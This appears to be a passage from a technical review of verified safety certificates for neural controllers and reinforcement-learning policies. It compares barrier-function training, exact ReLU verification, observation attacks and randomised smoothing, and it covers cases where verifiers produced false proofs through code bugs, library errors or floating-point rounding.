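N is a neural network and x₀ is a state that any reasonable safe set should contain, such as the equilibrium. The square is never negative, so subtracting it can only shrink the safe set. The square is zero at x₀, so x₀ always stays in the set. For the braking vehicle, N = v/2 with x₀ at rest gives h* = d − v − v²/4. Full braking raises this function by 2 per second at any speed, so the violations disappear. However, the new set is smaller than necessary. At speed 5 it requires a distance of 11.25 metres, although 6.25 would be enough. Training can reduce this excess, because it also adjusts how much of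 the rate of change the recipe adds.

To measure the violation in a given state, the attack has to find the best permitted input, which takes little computation. The rate of change of h* is linear in the input, and the permitted inputs form a region with flat sides, so the best input is always at a corner of that region. For a quadcopter with four rotors, each between zero and full power, the region has 16 corners, and the attack checks them all.

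Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Collect 500 states on the boundary of the claimed safe set, half of them at random and half from the previous round.
2. Use 20 steps of PGD to move each state along the boundary to where the violation is larger.
3. Retrain the network on the worst states, with the most weight on the largest violations.

Adding a term to the training loss enlarges the safe set. Liu and colleagues finished training in less than two hours when they used 50 or 100 counterexample states at a time. When they used one at a time, training never finished, probably because each correction caused a violation elsewhere.

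Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadcopter with a pendulum balanced on top. The system's ten state variables are five angles and their rates of change. The safety requirement limits the combined tilt of the quadcopter and pendulum to 45 degrees. For comparison, they also tuned a hand-designed, two-parameter barrier function for the same objective.

| | Learned | Hand-designed |
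|---|---|---|
| Boundary states with a violation (10,000 samples) | 1.00% | 21.32% |
| Largest violation that the attack found | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| Simulated runs that left the claimed safe set | 0.4–1.0% | 20–21% |
| Volume of the claimed safe set | 1 | 54 |

The violation rates compare two finished designs, so they do not measure how much training improved the network. Five training runs from different random starts all brought the violations close to zero. The hand-designed function has a much larger claimed safe set, and many of its violations are probably at extreme states outside the learned function's set.

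The learned function is not a certificate, because one boundary state in a hundred violates the inequality. A stronger attack, with 10,000 states and 50 steps, found a violation almost nine times the average severity. Liu and colleagues gave up formal guarantees to handle ten state variables. Their results do not show how many of the violations are dangerous, because they stopped each run just after it reached the boundary, and a quadcopter that leaves the claimed set may still stay within 45 degrees.

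A closer check was possible on a pendulum with two state variables, where a search with model predictive control found nearly all the states from which a safe run exists. The learned set covered 95 per cent of that region. Such a search is infeasible for the quadcopter. A safe set based on model predictive control had only 8 per cent of the learned set's volume, but it was larger in one cross-section, so the learned set leaves out some safe states.

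### Exact checks of ReLU barrier functions

If h is a ReLU network, its boundary consists of flat pieces. The set of active ReLUs is fixed on each piece, so the gradient of h is constant there. An exact verifier can therefore check each piece for a state where h falls under every permitted input.

The pieces alone are not enough, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

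with no limit on u. The safe region is a disc of radius 3, and the candidate h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| claims a diamond inside it. On every side of the diamond, some input satisfies the inequality. Near the top corner, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right side requires an input of about −5 or less and the left side one of about +5 or more. No input satisfies both, so the state leaves through the corner. This counterexample also exposes real danger. To stop x₂ from rising, x₁ would have to reach at least 5, far outside the disc.

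A random sample of boundary points would almost certainly miss the corner, because it is a single point. A gradient attack that tests the inequality only where h is smooth would also find no violation, however long it ran. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by training networks that are smooth everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check both the pieces and the places where they meet. They divide the state space into boxes and use bound propagation to find the boxes that the boundary might cross. Linear programs then identify the pieces that lie on the boundary, and a nonlinear optimiser searches each piece and each intersection for a counterexample. For a network with 64 ReLUs and two state variables, this took 2 seconds, while dReal had not finished after three hours. The largest case, a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with three layers of 32 ReLUs, had about 207,000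 combinations of active ReLUs to check and took 3.9 hours.

### Training on exact counterexamples

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, made this check fast enough to use during training. Their verifier finds one boundary piece and moves to its neighbours by switching one ReLU at a time, without searching the whole state space. It first runs simple tests, such as whether zero input is already enough, and solves the full problem only if they fail. For a system with eight state variables, the check took 22 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the 2023 method.

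They also train the network to have fewer boundary pieces, by penalising differences in which ReLUs are active at nearby boundary points. On the spacecraft this reduced the number of pieces about tenfold, to 627, and the claimed set still covered as much of the safe region as before. Like training on guaranteed bounds, this makes the proof easier without changing what an attack would find.

The synthesis loop calls the exact verifier whenever the current barrier function correctly sorts a set of sample states into safe and unsafe. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds that state to the training data. Within 50 passes through the data, 12 of 24 training runs with this feedback produced a certified barrier function, compared with 1 of 24 without it. Neither of the two test systems has a control input, so the runs tested the loop on sets that the plant must stay in without control.

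In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) simplify the check for loops with a fixed controller. They prove that the set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on any boundary piece, including its edges, so the verifier no longer has to examine combinations of pieces. If ten pieces meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to check 1,023 combinations, while the new one checks at most ten pieces.

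For nonlinear systems, Ren and colleagues search for counterexamples with an ordinary optimiser but use dReal for the proof, because the optimiser can miss the true minimum. They point out that the guarantees of the 2023 method hold only if its optimisers always find the true minimum.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained barrier functions on systems with two to six variables, proving 17 valid and disproving 7. The 2023 method verified five, all for the two-variable system. On the rest, it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The longest check took 8.6 hours, for a system with six state variables and a network with only 24 ReLUs. Ren and colleagues call their method the first that can disprove a ReLU barrier function. This can be true only for the invariance condition, because Zhang and colleagues had already rejected two half-trained barrier functions whose claimed safe sets overlapped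 the unsafe region.

### After passing a weaker test

The share of barrier functions that pass an exact check varies widely:

| Source and training | Passed the exact check |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023, fully trained | 25 of 25 |
| *SEEV*, without counterexamples | 1 of 24 |
| *SEEV*, with counterexamples | 12 of 24 |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 of 24 |

The table shows that success depends strongly on how the network was trained. On the same two-variable benchmark, all 14 networks passed in 2023, while none of the 12 *SEEV* runs without counterexamples did. The verifiers cannot be ranked from this table because the systems, training methods and time limits differ.

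Some barrier functions that passed a sampling test later failed an exact check. In *SEEV*, the verifier runs only after the sample test succeeds, so every counterexample that entered training came from a barrier function that had passed the test. The number of such functions is unknown. The 23 failures without counterexamples may include runs that never passed the test, so 23 is only an upper limit on how many in that group passed it and then failed the exact check. The test was also weak, because it checked the sign of h at sample states but not the barrier inequality.

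Ren and colleagues disproved seven functions with the exact check, but this count does not show whether an attack would have found the same errors. For each system and number of layers, the smallest network passed, and most failures were among the larger ones. Larger networks usually have more boundary pieces, so there are more places where a sample could miss an error. But with only one network of each size, this pattern could be chance.

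None of these experiments ran a strong gradient attack until it found nothing and then checked the same barrier function exactly, so it is unknown how often such an attack misses a violation. The exception is the corner example, where an attack that tests only smooth points is certain to miss one. The quadcopter's barrier function cannot be used to measure the miss rate, because sampling alone already found violations. The ReLU methods also cannot check it, because its activation functions are smooth, and *SEEV* lists exact verification of non-ReLU networks as an open problem.

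Bound propagation also works on functions that are not piecewise linear. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies it to control barrier functions, and Li and colleagues include barrier conditions among the inequalities that α,β-CROWN can check over a box of states. A proof for the quadcopter would have to cover ten state variables, two more than the largest system in Yang and colleagues' stability proofs.

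## Reinforcement-learning policies with disturbed observations

Lyapunov and barrier functions describe states that a control loop must reach or must not leave. A reinforcement-learning policy is usually trained to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, for example one point for every metre a simulated robot walks. A certificate for such a policy either gives a lower bound on the total reward under attack or proves that the attack cannot change the policy's action in a given state. Much of this research studies observation attacks, which disturb only the policy's sensor readings.

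### Certified and attacked returns

The return of an episode is its total reward. Theoretical analyses usually use a discounted return, in which a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. At each step, the attacker makes the policy act on a state that differs from the true one by at most ε in each coordinate. The worst-case return is the lowest average return that any such attacker can cause.

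For a given ε, a certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return and an attack gives an upper bound. To turn these bounds into margins, a designer must set a required return, such as 80. A weak attack needs a larger ε to push the return below 80, so it overestimates the margin.

### Attacks that look ahead

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the observation with a single gradient step of size ε that pushes the policy away from the action it would have chosen. PGD takes several smaller steps. Both methods perturb each observation separately to change the action, regardless of how much reward the policy loses as a result.

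Suppose a robot earns a point for each of ten steps along a route. At the second step, an attacker can make it pause, which loses one point, or turn into a side street, which loses nothing at that step but leads to a dead end where the robot earns nothing more. An attacker who considers only the immediate loss will make the robot pause, leaving a return of 9, while one who plans ahead will make it turn, leaving a return of 2.

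The standard attacks that plan ahead date from 2020 to 2022. Robust Sarsa trains a network to estimate how much reward the policy will still collect after each action, then searches for the disturbance that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimate. SA-RL trains the attacker as a second reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is the negative of the policy's. PA-AD also uses reinforcement learning, but only to learn which wrong action to aim for, and it computes the matching disturbance separately. On the cart-pole whose minimum is known exactly, a learned attacker came within about 3 per cent of that minimum.

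An attack that uses more computation can be less effective. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained one shared policy to steer four robots to their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Without an attack, 95.8 per cent of the robots reached their goals. When the attacker could change each observed value by up to 0.20, a single gradient step cut this to 2.5 per cent. Ten-step PGD with the best of five random starts is normally the stronger attack, but 72.5 per cent of the robots still arrived under it.

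Both attacks are designed to turn the robot away from its usual action, not to keep it from its goal. The single-step attack is deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same position may make the same mistake each time and stay stuck. PGD's random start varies the mistake, which may let the robot escape. Whatever the reason, testing with PGD alone would have made this policy look fairly robust.

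Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each policy, compared with between 30 and 216 in earlier studies. Testing one policy on one task took 1,382 processor-hours. The tasks use three simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper.

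No attack was the strongest in every case. Across eight training methods and three tasks, Robust Sarsa caused the lowest return in 13 of 24 cases, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3. The choice of attack can greatly affect the score. One Walker2d policy scored 4,434 points without an attack, 3,108 under SA-RL, 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and 1,603 under PA-AD.

Even these returns under attack probably overstate the policies' robustness. For each method, Andam and colleagues report the policy that did best under attack, which favours policies whose attackers happened to train badly. They also average only the middle half of the episode returns, so a policy that falls over in a tenth of its runs can still appear unaffected.

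### Output bounds at a single step

The first kind of certificate applies bound propagation to a box of possible observations around the true state. Suppose a policy estimates the return of two actions and takes the one with the higher estimate. If the estimate stays between 7 and 10 for the first action and between 5 and 6 for the second over the whole box, no attack that keeps the observation inside the box can change the choice.

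If such a proof holds at every step of a run, the attacker cannot change the run, and its certified return equals its clean return. If the attacker can change even one action, the run may branch, and the proof has to cover every branch. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews two early methods. CROP (2022) bounds the return by searching through the possible changes of action. CARRL (2020) uses the ranges to choose the action with the highest guaranteed value. If the first action's estimate could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and the second's could be no lower than 5, CARRL would choose the second.

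With continuous actions, almost any disturbance changes the action slightly, so the proof has to limit how much the change costs. A policy of this type usually draws its action from a probability distribution. Let D be the total variation distance between the distributions with and without the attack, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If no single reward exceeds R in size, then

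loss of return ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × average D.

At each step, the attack changes the action with probability about D. A changed action can at worst turn all later rewards from R to −R, a loss of 2R/(1 − γ). The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps at which this can happen.

This bound is usually too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it allows a loss of 20,000 times D. But the discounted return always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. Most actions affect the return less than the bound allows for, because a robot that misplaces one step can often recover.

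Andam and colleagues also corrected the constant in this formula to 1/(1 − γ)². A widely used version from 2020 has 1 + γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 1 per cent too small at γ = 0.99.

### Training with a tolerated loss

Even a loose bound can guide training. Three older methods add a robustness term to the training objective, each in a different way:

- SA (2020) penalises the largest change in the action distribution that a permitted disturbance can cause.
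- Radial (2021) computes the usual training loss as if good actions had their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest.
- WocaR-RL (2022) prefers actions that still lead to a good return under attack.

Andam and colleagues proved that the Radial and WocaR-RL terms also limit the loss of return if the SA penalty is added to them. Their experiments are consistent with this. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL alone scored 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the strongest attack. Adding the SA penalty raised the return under the strongest attack to 4,397.

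Their own RaC methods set a limit on the loss instead of a fixed weight for the robustness term. In two of them, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the designer chooses the maximum share of the clean return that can be lost to an attack. Training gives robustness more weight when the estimated upper bound on the loss exceeds this tolerance, and less weight otherwise.

If the upper bound really were below the tolerance, this would be a certificate. The implementation gives up that guarantee to keep training stable. It drops the terms that account for changes in the policy between updates, and it uses the largest reward seen in the latest runs in place of the largest possible one. The measured losses show the effect:

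| Task | Method | Tolerated loss | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 50% | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 20% | 5,903 | 3,728 | 37% |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 20% | 2,276 | 1,074 | 53% |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 20% | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 10% | 5,763 | 3,866 | 33% |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 10% | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

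In five of six cases, an attack reduced the return by more than the tolerance. The comparison is rough, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns and the measurements cover whole episodes, but most of the differences are large. The two methods are still useful, since in each of the three tasks one of them had the highest return under attack of all eight methods. But that result rests only on the attacks tested, and stronger ones could lower these returns.

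### Pruning the network

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, study policies that have some of their weights removed during training. Their certificate uses an upper bound L on how steeply the network's output can change. To get L, they take the smaller of two measures of the size of each layer's weights and multiply the results across layers. The loss of return under attack is then at most a constant times L times ε. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either measure, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

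The theorem is about the bound, however, and the actual loss can move the other way. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

with two hidden units that cancel. Its output is always zero, so no attack on x has any effect. If pruning removes the second term, the output becomes ReLU(x), which an attacker can change. The upper bound L falls from 2 to 1.41, while the true slope rises from 0 to 1. Pruning has improved the certificate and made the network less robust.

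The bound is also loose because it builds on the total variation formula (with the uncorrected constant, which does not affect the argument about pruning). With γ = 0.99, action noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the usual limit of ε = 0.075 for Hopper, the bound is informative only if L is below about a third. A network that reacts so weakly to its sensors would probably not keep a hopping robot upright.

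Pedley and colleagues found that moderate pruning often helped policies, which they tested with four attacks, including Robust Sarsa and a PGD attack on the action distribution. The best balance of clean and attacked returns came at 30 to 50 per cent pruning for Hopper and Walker2d and at 50 to 70 per cent for HalfCheetah. At these levels, attacked returns were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the unpruned policy. On Walker2d, attacked returns collapsed beyond 50 per cent pruning. None of the four attacks trains an adversary with reinforcement learning, as SA-RL and PA-AD do, so the attacked returns may overstate the policies' robustness.

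### Smoothing over a whole episode

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. An attacker's small change to an observation is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it cannot change the probabilities of the outcomes by much. This reasoning does not depend on the network's weights.

In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended this idea from single images to whole episodes. Suppose that without an attack, the smoothed policy reaches a certain return with probability p. The attacker has a total budget B for the episode, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Under any such attack, the policy still reaches that return with a probability of at least

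Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For p = 0.9 and B/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is about 0.78. An attack with a budget of half the noise level therefore cannot lower the probability of success from 90 per cent to below 78 per cent. With B/σ = 1 the guaranteed minimum is 61 per cent, and with B/σ = 2 it is 24 per cent.

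The formula comes from the worst case. In an episode with a single observation, for example, a policy that succeeds whenever the noise is below 1.28σ has a 0.9 probability of success. If the attacker adds 0.5σ, the policy succeeds only when the noise is below 0.78σ, which has probability 0.78. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that no event with probability 0.9 loses more probability from a shift of this size.

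In a longer episode, the attacker can watch what happens and adapt. Li and colleagues report that Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the lemma to such attackers and showed that the worst case has the same form as an attack that uses its whole budget on the first observation. The single-observation formula therefore holds for the entire episode.

The same formula also bounds the average return. If a policy earns 100 points with probability 0.9 and 50 otherwise, its average is 95. With B/σ = 0.5, it still earns 100 points with probability at least 0.78, so its average stays above 89.

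The bound holds for any network, but the budget covers the whole episode. The attacks on HalfCheetah may change each of 17 sensor values by 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps, which amounts to a budget of about 19.6. To keep B/σ at 0.5, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 39. The normalised sensor values typically vary by about 1, so the policy's input would be almost entirely noise. Smoothing can therefore certify brief or very small disturbances but not the persistent ones in these attacks.

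### Certificates for risk-averse goals

An average return can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the return, E is the average over episodes, and β is negative. If a policy scores 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its average is 0.9, but with β = −0.6 this measure is 0.87. A more negative β gives more weight to failures.

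The certificate builds on ReCePS, a 2024 method for average returns. An attack on a smoothed policy shifts the probability distribution of the observations, by at most a distance set by the size of the attack. The method considers every distribution within that distance, including many that no attack could produce, and finds the lowest value of the measure among them. This reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns. The method then estimates the bound from sampled episodes, with 99 per cent confidence.

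Including distributions that no attack can produce makes the bound looser. When the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the method measures distance by total variation. An attack of half the noise level can move the distribution by at most 0.197, so a success probability of 0.9 might fall to 0.70. The formula for a whole episode gives 0.78 for the same attack. When the limit is on the sum of squares, the method uses a tighter family of distances.

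The derivation also assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the first disturbance affects everything that follows, but that alone would not cover an attacker who also disturbs later observations. The 2021 result for adaptive attackers suggests that the bound may extend to such an attacker, but Li and colleagues do not prove this for their own measure.

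The experiments cover a simulated lunar lander, a cart-pole and a machine-maintenance task. Policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than those trained for average return, even when the certificate was for average return. In the lunar lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

Risk aversion may help against the attack because it makes the policy repair the machine earlier. The machine wears out gradually, and repairing it costs 2 early on or 5 at the last stage of wear. When the attacker makes a badly worn machine look healthier, a risk-averse policy often still orders the repair. A policy that is too risk-averse wastes money repairing machines that are nearly new.

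The advantage was largest for large attacks, where the certificates guarantee very little. The noise for the lunar lander had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the attack budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.25, an outcome with a 99.9 per cent probability without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 3 per cent under attack. The bound then depends mostly on the worst returns, which risk-averse training is designed to raise. Li and colleagues report no attacks on these policies, so the bounds cannot be compared with returns under attack.

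### A certificate for a policy that nobody deploys

Smoothing can also certify single actions. If the policy chooses the same action with probability p when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an observation, no change with a total size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed policy's most likely action. Ahmed computed this radius for the path-finding robots, with σ = 0.10, at 1,500 states from their runs. Two training methods included attacked observations, and one of them also had a MACER term, which rewards a large certified radius. Two other policies were trained for a large radius in a separate, later step.

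| Training | Clean success | Success under the worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With attacks and MACER | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER afterwards | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| With attacks, MACER afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst under attack. Its radius was near the maximum of about 0.22 that 500 noise samples per state allow, so it chose the same action under almost any noise, but that action was often wrong. Ahmed attributes this to the separate training step, which used runs of an earlier policy and did not prepare the new one for the states its own actions led to.

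The two success columns describe the policy without added noise, while the radius describes the smoothed policy, and the two policies can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose a policy turns left when its sensor reads between 0.50 and 0.52 and otherwise goes straight. At a reading of 0.49, with added noise of σ = 0.10, it goes straight 92 per cent of the time, so the smoothed policy has a certified radius of 0.14. The unsmoothed policy turns left if the reading rises by just over 0.01.

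The certificate would hold only if the robots ran the smoothed policy. Smoothing reduces clean success to about 65 per cent for all the training methods, so Ahmed deploys the unsmoothed policy and treats the radius only as an indicator of how smooth the network is. Ahmed states this clearly, but a reader who saw only the table might mistake the radius for a guarantee.

The radius limits the combined change to all 75 values that a robot observes, while the attacks limit the change to each value separately. If an attacker changes every value equally, a combined change of 0.141 allows 0.016 per value, about a twelfth of the limit in the attack that stopped most of the robots running the ordinary policy. This certificate would not have covered that attack even for a smoothed policy.

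### Certificates from sampled episodes

A supplier may offer the policy only as a service that receives observations and returns actions, so the buyer has no access to the network. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for this case. The buyer runs 10,000 independent episodes under a chosen kind of noise and counts the failures. An episode fails if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. The Clopper–Pearson method converts the count into an upper bound on the true failure rate.

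If no episode fails, for example, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.05 per cent. The bounds are corrected for testing nine noise settings, so all nine hold at once with 90 per cent confidence. A policy passes a setting if its bound is at most 5 per cent.

One policy for a simulated four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5 per cent of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent. A certificate for task reward alone would not have revealed these safety violations.

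Randomised smoothing also relies on sampled episodes, but the defender samples the noise and the guarantee covers every attack within the budget. In *CORE-RL*, the noise represents disturbances from the environment, and the guarantee is statistical rather than worst-case, covering only noise from the same distribution. On the cart-pole with the disturbed sensor, a million steps of random noise produced only a sixth of the deviation that a designed attack achieved.

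One of the noise types carries the label "adversarial". The description gives its size limit and says that it needs no access to the policy's parameters or gradients, but it names no objective that the noise maximises and no search for harmful values. The results for a simulated car suggest that nothing optimised it. The table shows the car's safest policy, with noise on the observations only:

| Noise | Failures | Upper bound | Decision |
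|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
| "Adversarial", up to 0.03 | 4.4% | 4.9% | pass |
| "Adversarial", up to 0.06 | 4.7% | 5.2% | fail |
| Uniform, 0.05 | 56.2% | 57.3% | fail |
| Normal, 0.05 | 74.1% | 75.1% | fail |

The policy fails without noise but passes under a supposed attack. A worst-case certificate could not give this result, because an attacker with a limit of 0.03 can do nothing. The first three failure rates differ by about as much as we would expect by chance, so the noise had no measurable effect.

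Uniform noise of up to 0.05, by contrast, made 56 per cent of the episodes fail. This noise scales with the range of each sensor, and the "adversarial" limit of 0.06 may use different units. If the units are the same, the limit allows this noise as an attack, so the worst-case failure rate is at least 56 per cent.

The test also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of possible returns, to give a lower bound on the average reward. For this policy, the average without noise was 23 and the lower bound was −277. The gap of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000, far wider than the typical returns, so the bound gives almost no information about the reward.

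A buyer without access to the network could still test against an optimised attack. SA-RL requires only the policy's responses and the resulting rewards, so the buyer could train an attacker first and then sample 10,000 new episodes with it. Those episodes would give a valid upper bound on the failure rate under that attacker, though a stronger attacker might cause more failures.

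## Certificates that did not hold for the system as built

A correct certificate rules out every failure inside its margin, but only for the property and system used in the proof. Researchers have documented four reasons a system may still fail inside that margin: the code may have checked the wrong property, the verifier may contain a bug, the hardware may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, or the plant may differ from its model.

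### A minimum in place of a maximum

Wu and colleagues, who brought PGD into the training of Lyapunov functions, also reported a certified controller for an aircraft moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. The Lyapunov function V had to decrease at every state whose largest coordinate in absolute value was between 0.1 and 1. The lower limit was meant to exclude only a small box around the target, but Yang and colleagues found that the code applied it to the smallest coordinate, which excluded every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value.

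With two state variables, the code skipped the state (0.05, 0.8) because 0.05 is below 0.1, even though the state belongs to the intended region because 0.8 is above 0.1. In six dimensions, the code excluded every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1. These states make up 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, of the box, compared with a millionth for the intended exclusion.

These states matter even more than their volume suggests, because any run that approaches the target has to pass through them. They form slabs that divide the box into 64 blocks, one for each combination of coordinate signs, and the target lies within the slabs because all its coordinates are zero. Nothing prevented V from rising in the slabs, so the proof did not establish convergence even for runs that started in the part it covered.

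Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the code available on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues had corrected the error by 29 December, but training on the aircraft then no longer succeeded. The largest system their method has verified is therefore the cart-pole, with four state variables. This does not prove that the original aircraft controller was unsafe, because its V may have fallen in the slabs as well, though the failed retraining makes this unlikely.

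An attack can reveal such an error only if it does not share the faulty code. A PGD search that takes its region from the same function skips the same slabs. A simpler test is to draw random states from the region described in the paper and check whether the code includes them. That would have been enough here, because the code would have rejected nearly half of them.

### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

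Even when the property is the right one, a programming error can make a verifier return a false proof. Such errors are hard to notice because, when one verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a violation, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set of image classifiers as proved. No other participant could produce a counterexample, and the proofs were found to be unsound only later.

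In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test networks with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small classifiers on random data and planted ten counterexamples in each. Each counterexample is an input that the network misclassifies even though it lies within the allowed distance of a correctly classified input. Training also made the networks resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier could not find a counterexample with a quick PGD search. The researchers then attacked every network with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each and with a collection of other attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, and the benchmark includes only those 206.

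Three of the four verifiers claimed proofs of properties that were false:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Planted counterexamples "proved" absent |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by ReLU | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by region | two with average pooling | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting by ReLU | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting by region | two with average pooling | 4 of 10 |
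| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh units, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |

The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither of them supports transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces a window of values with their mean and then moves the window along. Both verifiers compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Where it did not, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug with the help of the test cases. The episode also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share a library. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

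No verifier made a false claim about the fully connected networks or the ordinary convolutional ones with ReLUs. This is reassuring because most stability proofs involve small, fully connected controllers. But those proofs also require bounds on sines, cosines and products of uncertain quantities, which the benchmark does not test in a control setting. Planted counterexamples could fill that gap. For example, a designer could build a candidate Lyapunov function that rises in one small, known region and check whether the verifier accepts it.

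The hidden counterexamples also show that a violation can occupy a region so thin that even millions of gradient steps miss it. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted inputs were from the nearest correctly classified input they could find. The average distance was below 0.001, while the attacker could change each input value by 0.2 on one network and 0.5 on the other. The benchmark does not show how common such regions are, because the networks were deliberately trained to contain them.

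*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this test in which every property is false. This version is weaker because its published description reveals the answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary properties so that developers could not assume every proof was wrong. The rules of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* strongly discourage false results by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. When verifiers disagree, however, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof is not penalized if nobody finds a counterexample.

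### Rounding and the order of addition

A bug-free verifier may still prove a statement about a network that differs from the one that runs. Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation. The standard double-precision format has 53 binary digits of precision, so between 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers.

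In floating-point arithmetic, the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with three numbers: 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. Adding 2⁵³ and 1 first gives 2⁵³, because the exact sum is odd and rounds down, and subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ from itself before adding 1 gives the exact answer, 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

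A small version of this problem affects the scalar loop, whose controller computes u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1). In single precision, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If x is 10⁻⁸, x + 1 rounds to 1 and the command is zero, so the state grows by 20 per cent. A proof over the real numbers shows that V = |x| falls at every state near the target, but the deployed loop keeps moving within about 10⁻⁷ of zero instead of settling there.

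Such an error is harmless near the target, but it can break a proof that has no slack. In the scalar loop, for example, the worst next state from the set |x| ≤ 2 is exactly 2 at the certified margin of 0.6, so any rounding error in the wrong direction carries the state out of the set. Certificates found by bisection tend to have no slack, because the search raises the certified level until the proof fails. Rounding errors in the command have the same effect as a disturbance w, so the proof can be repaired by subtracting their bound from the margin. If they never exceed 0.001, the set is still invariant for disturbances up to 0.599.

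Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever the number format and order of operations. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Suppose a network sums 1, a very large number and the negative of that number, and a property requires the result to be at least 0.5. A verifier that subtracts the large number from itself first gets exactly 1 and proves the property, but a deployed network that first adds 1 to the large number loses the 1 to rounding and returns 0.

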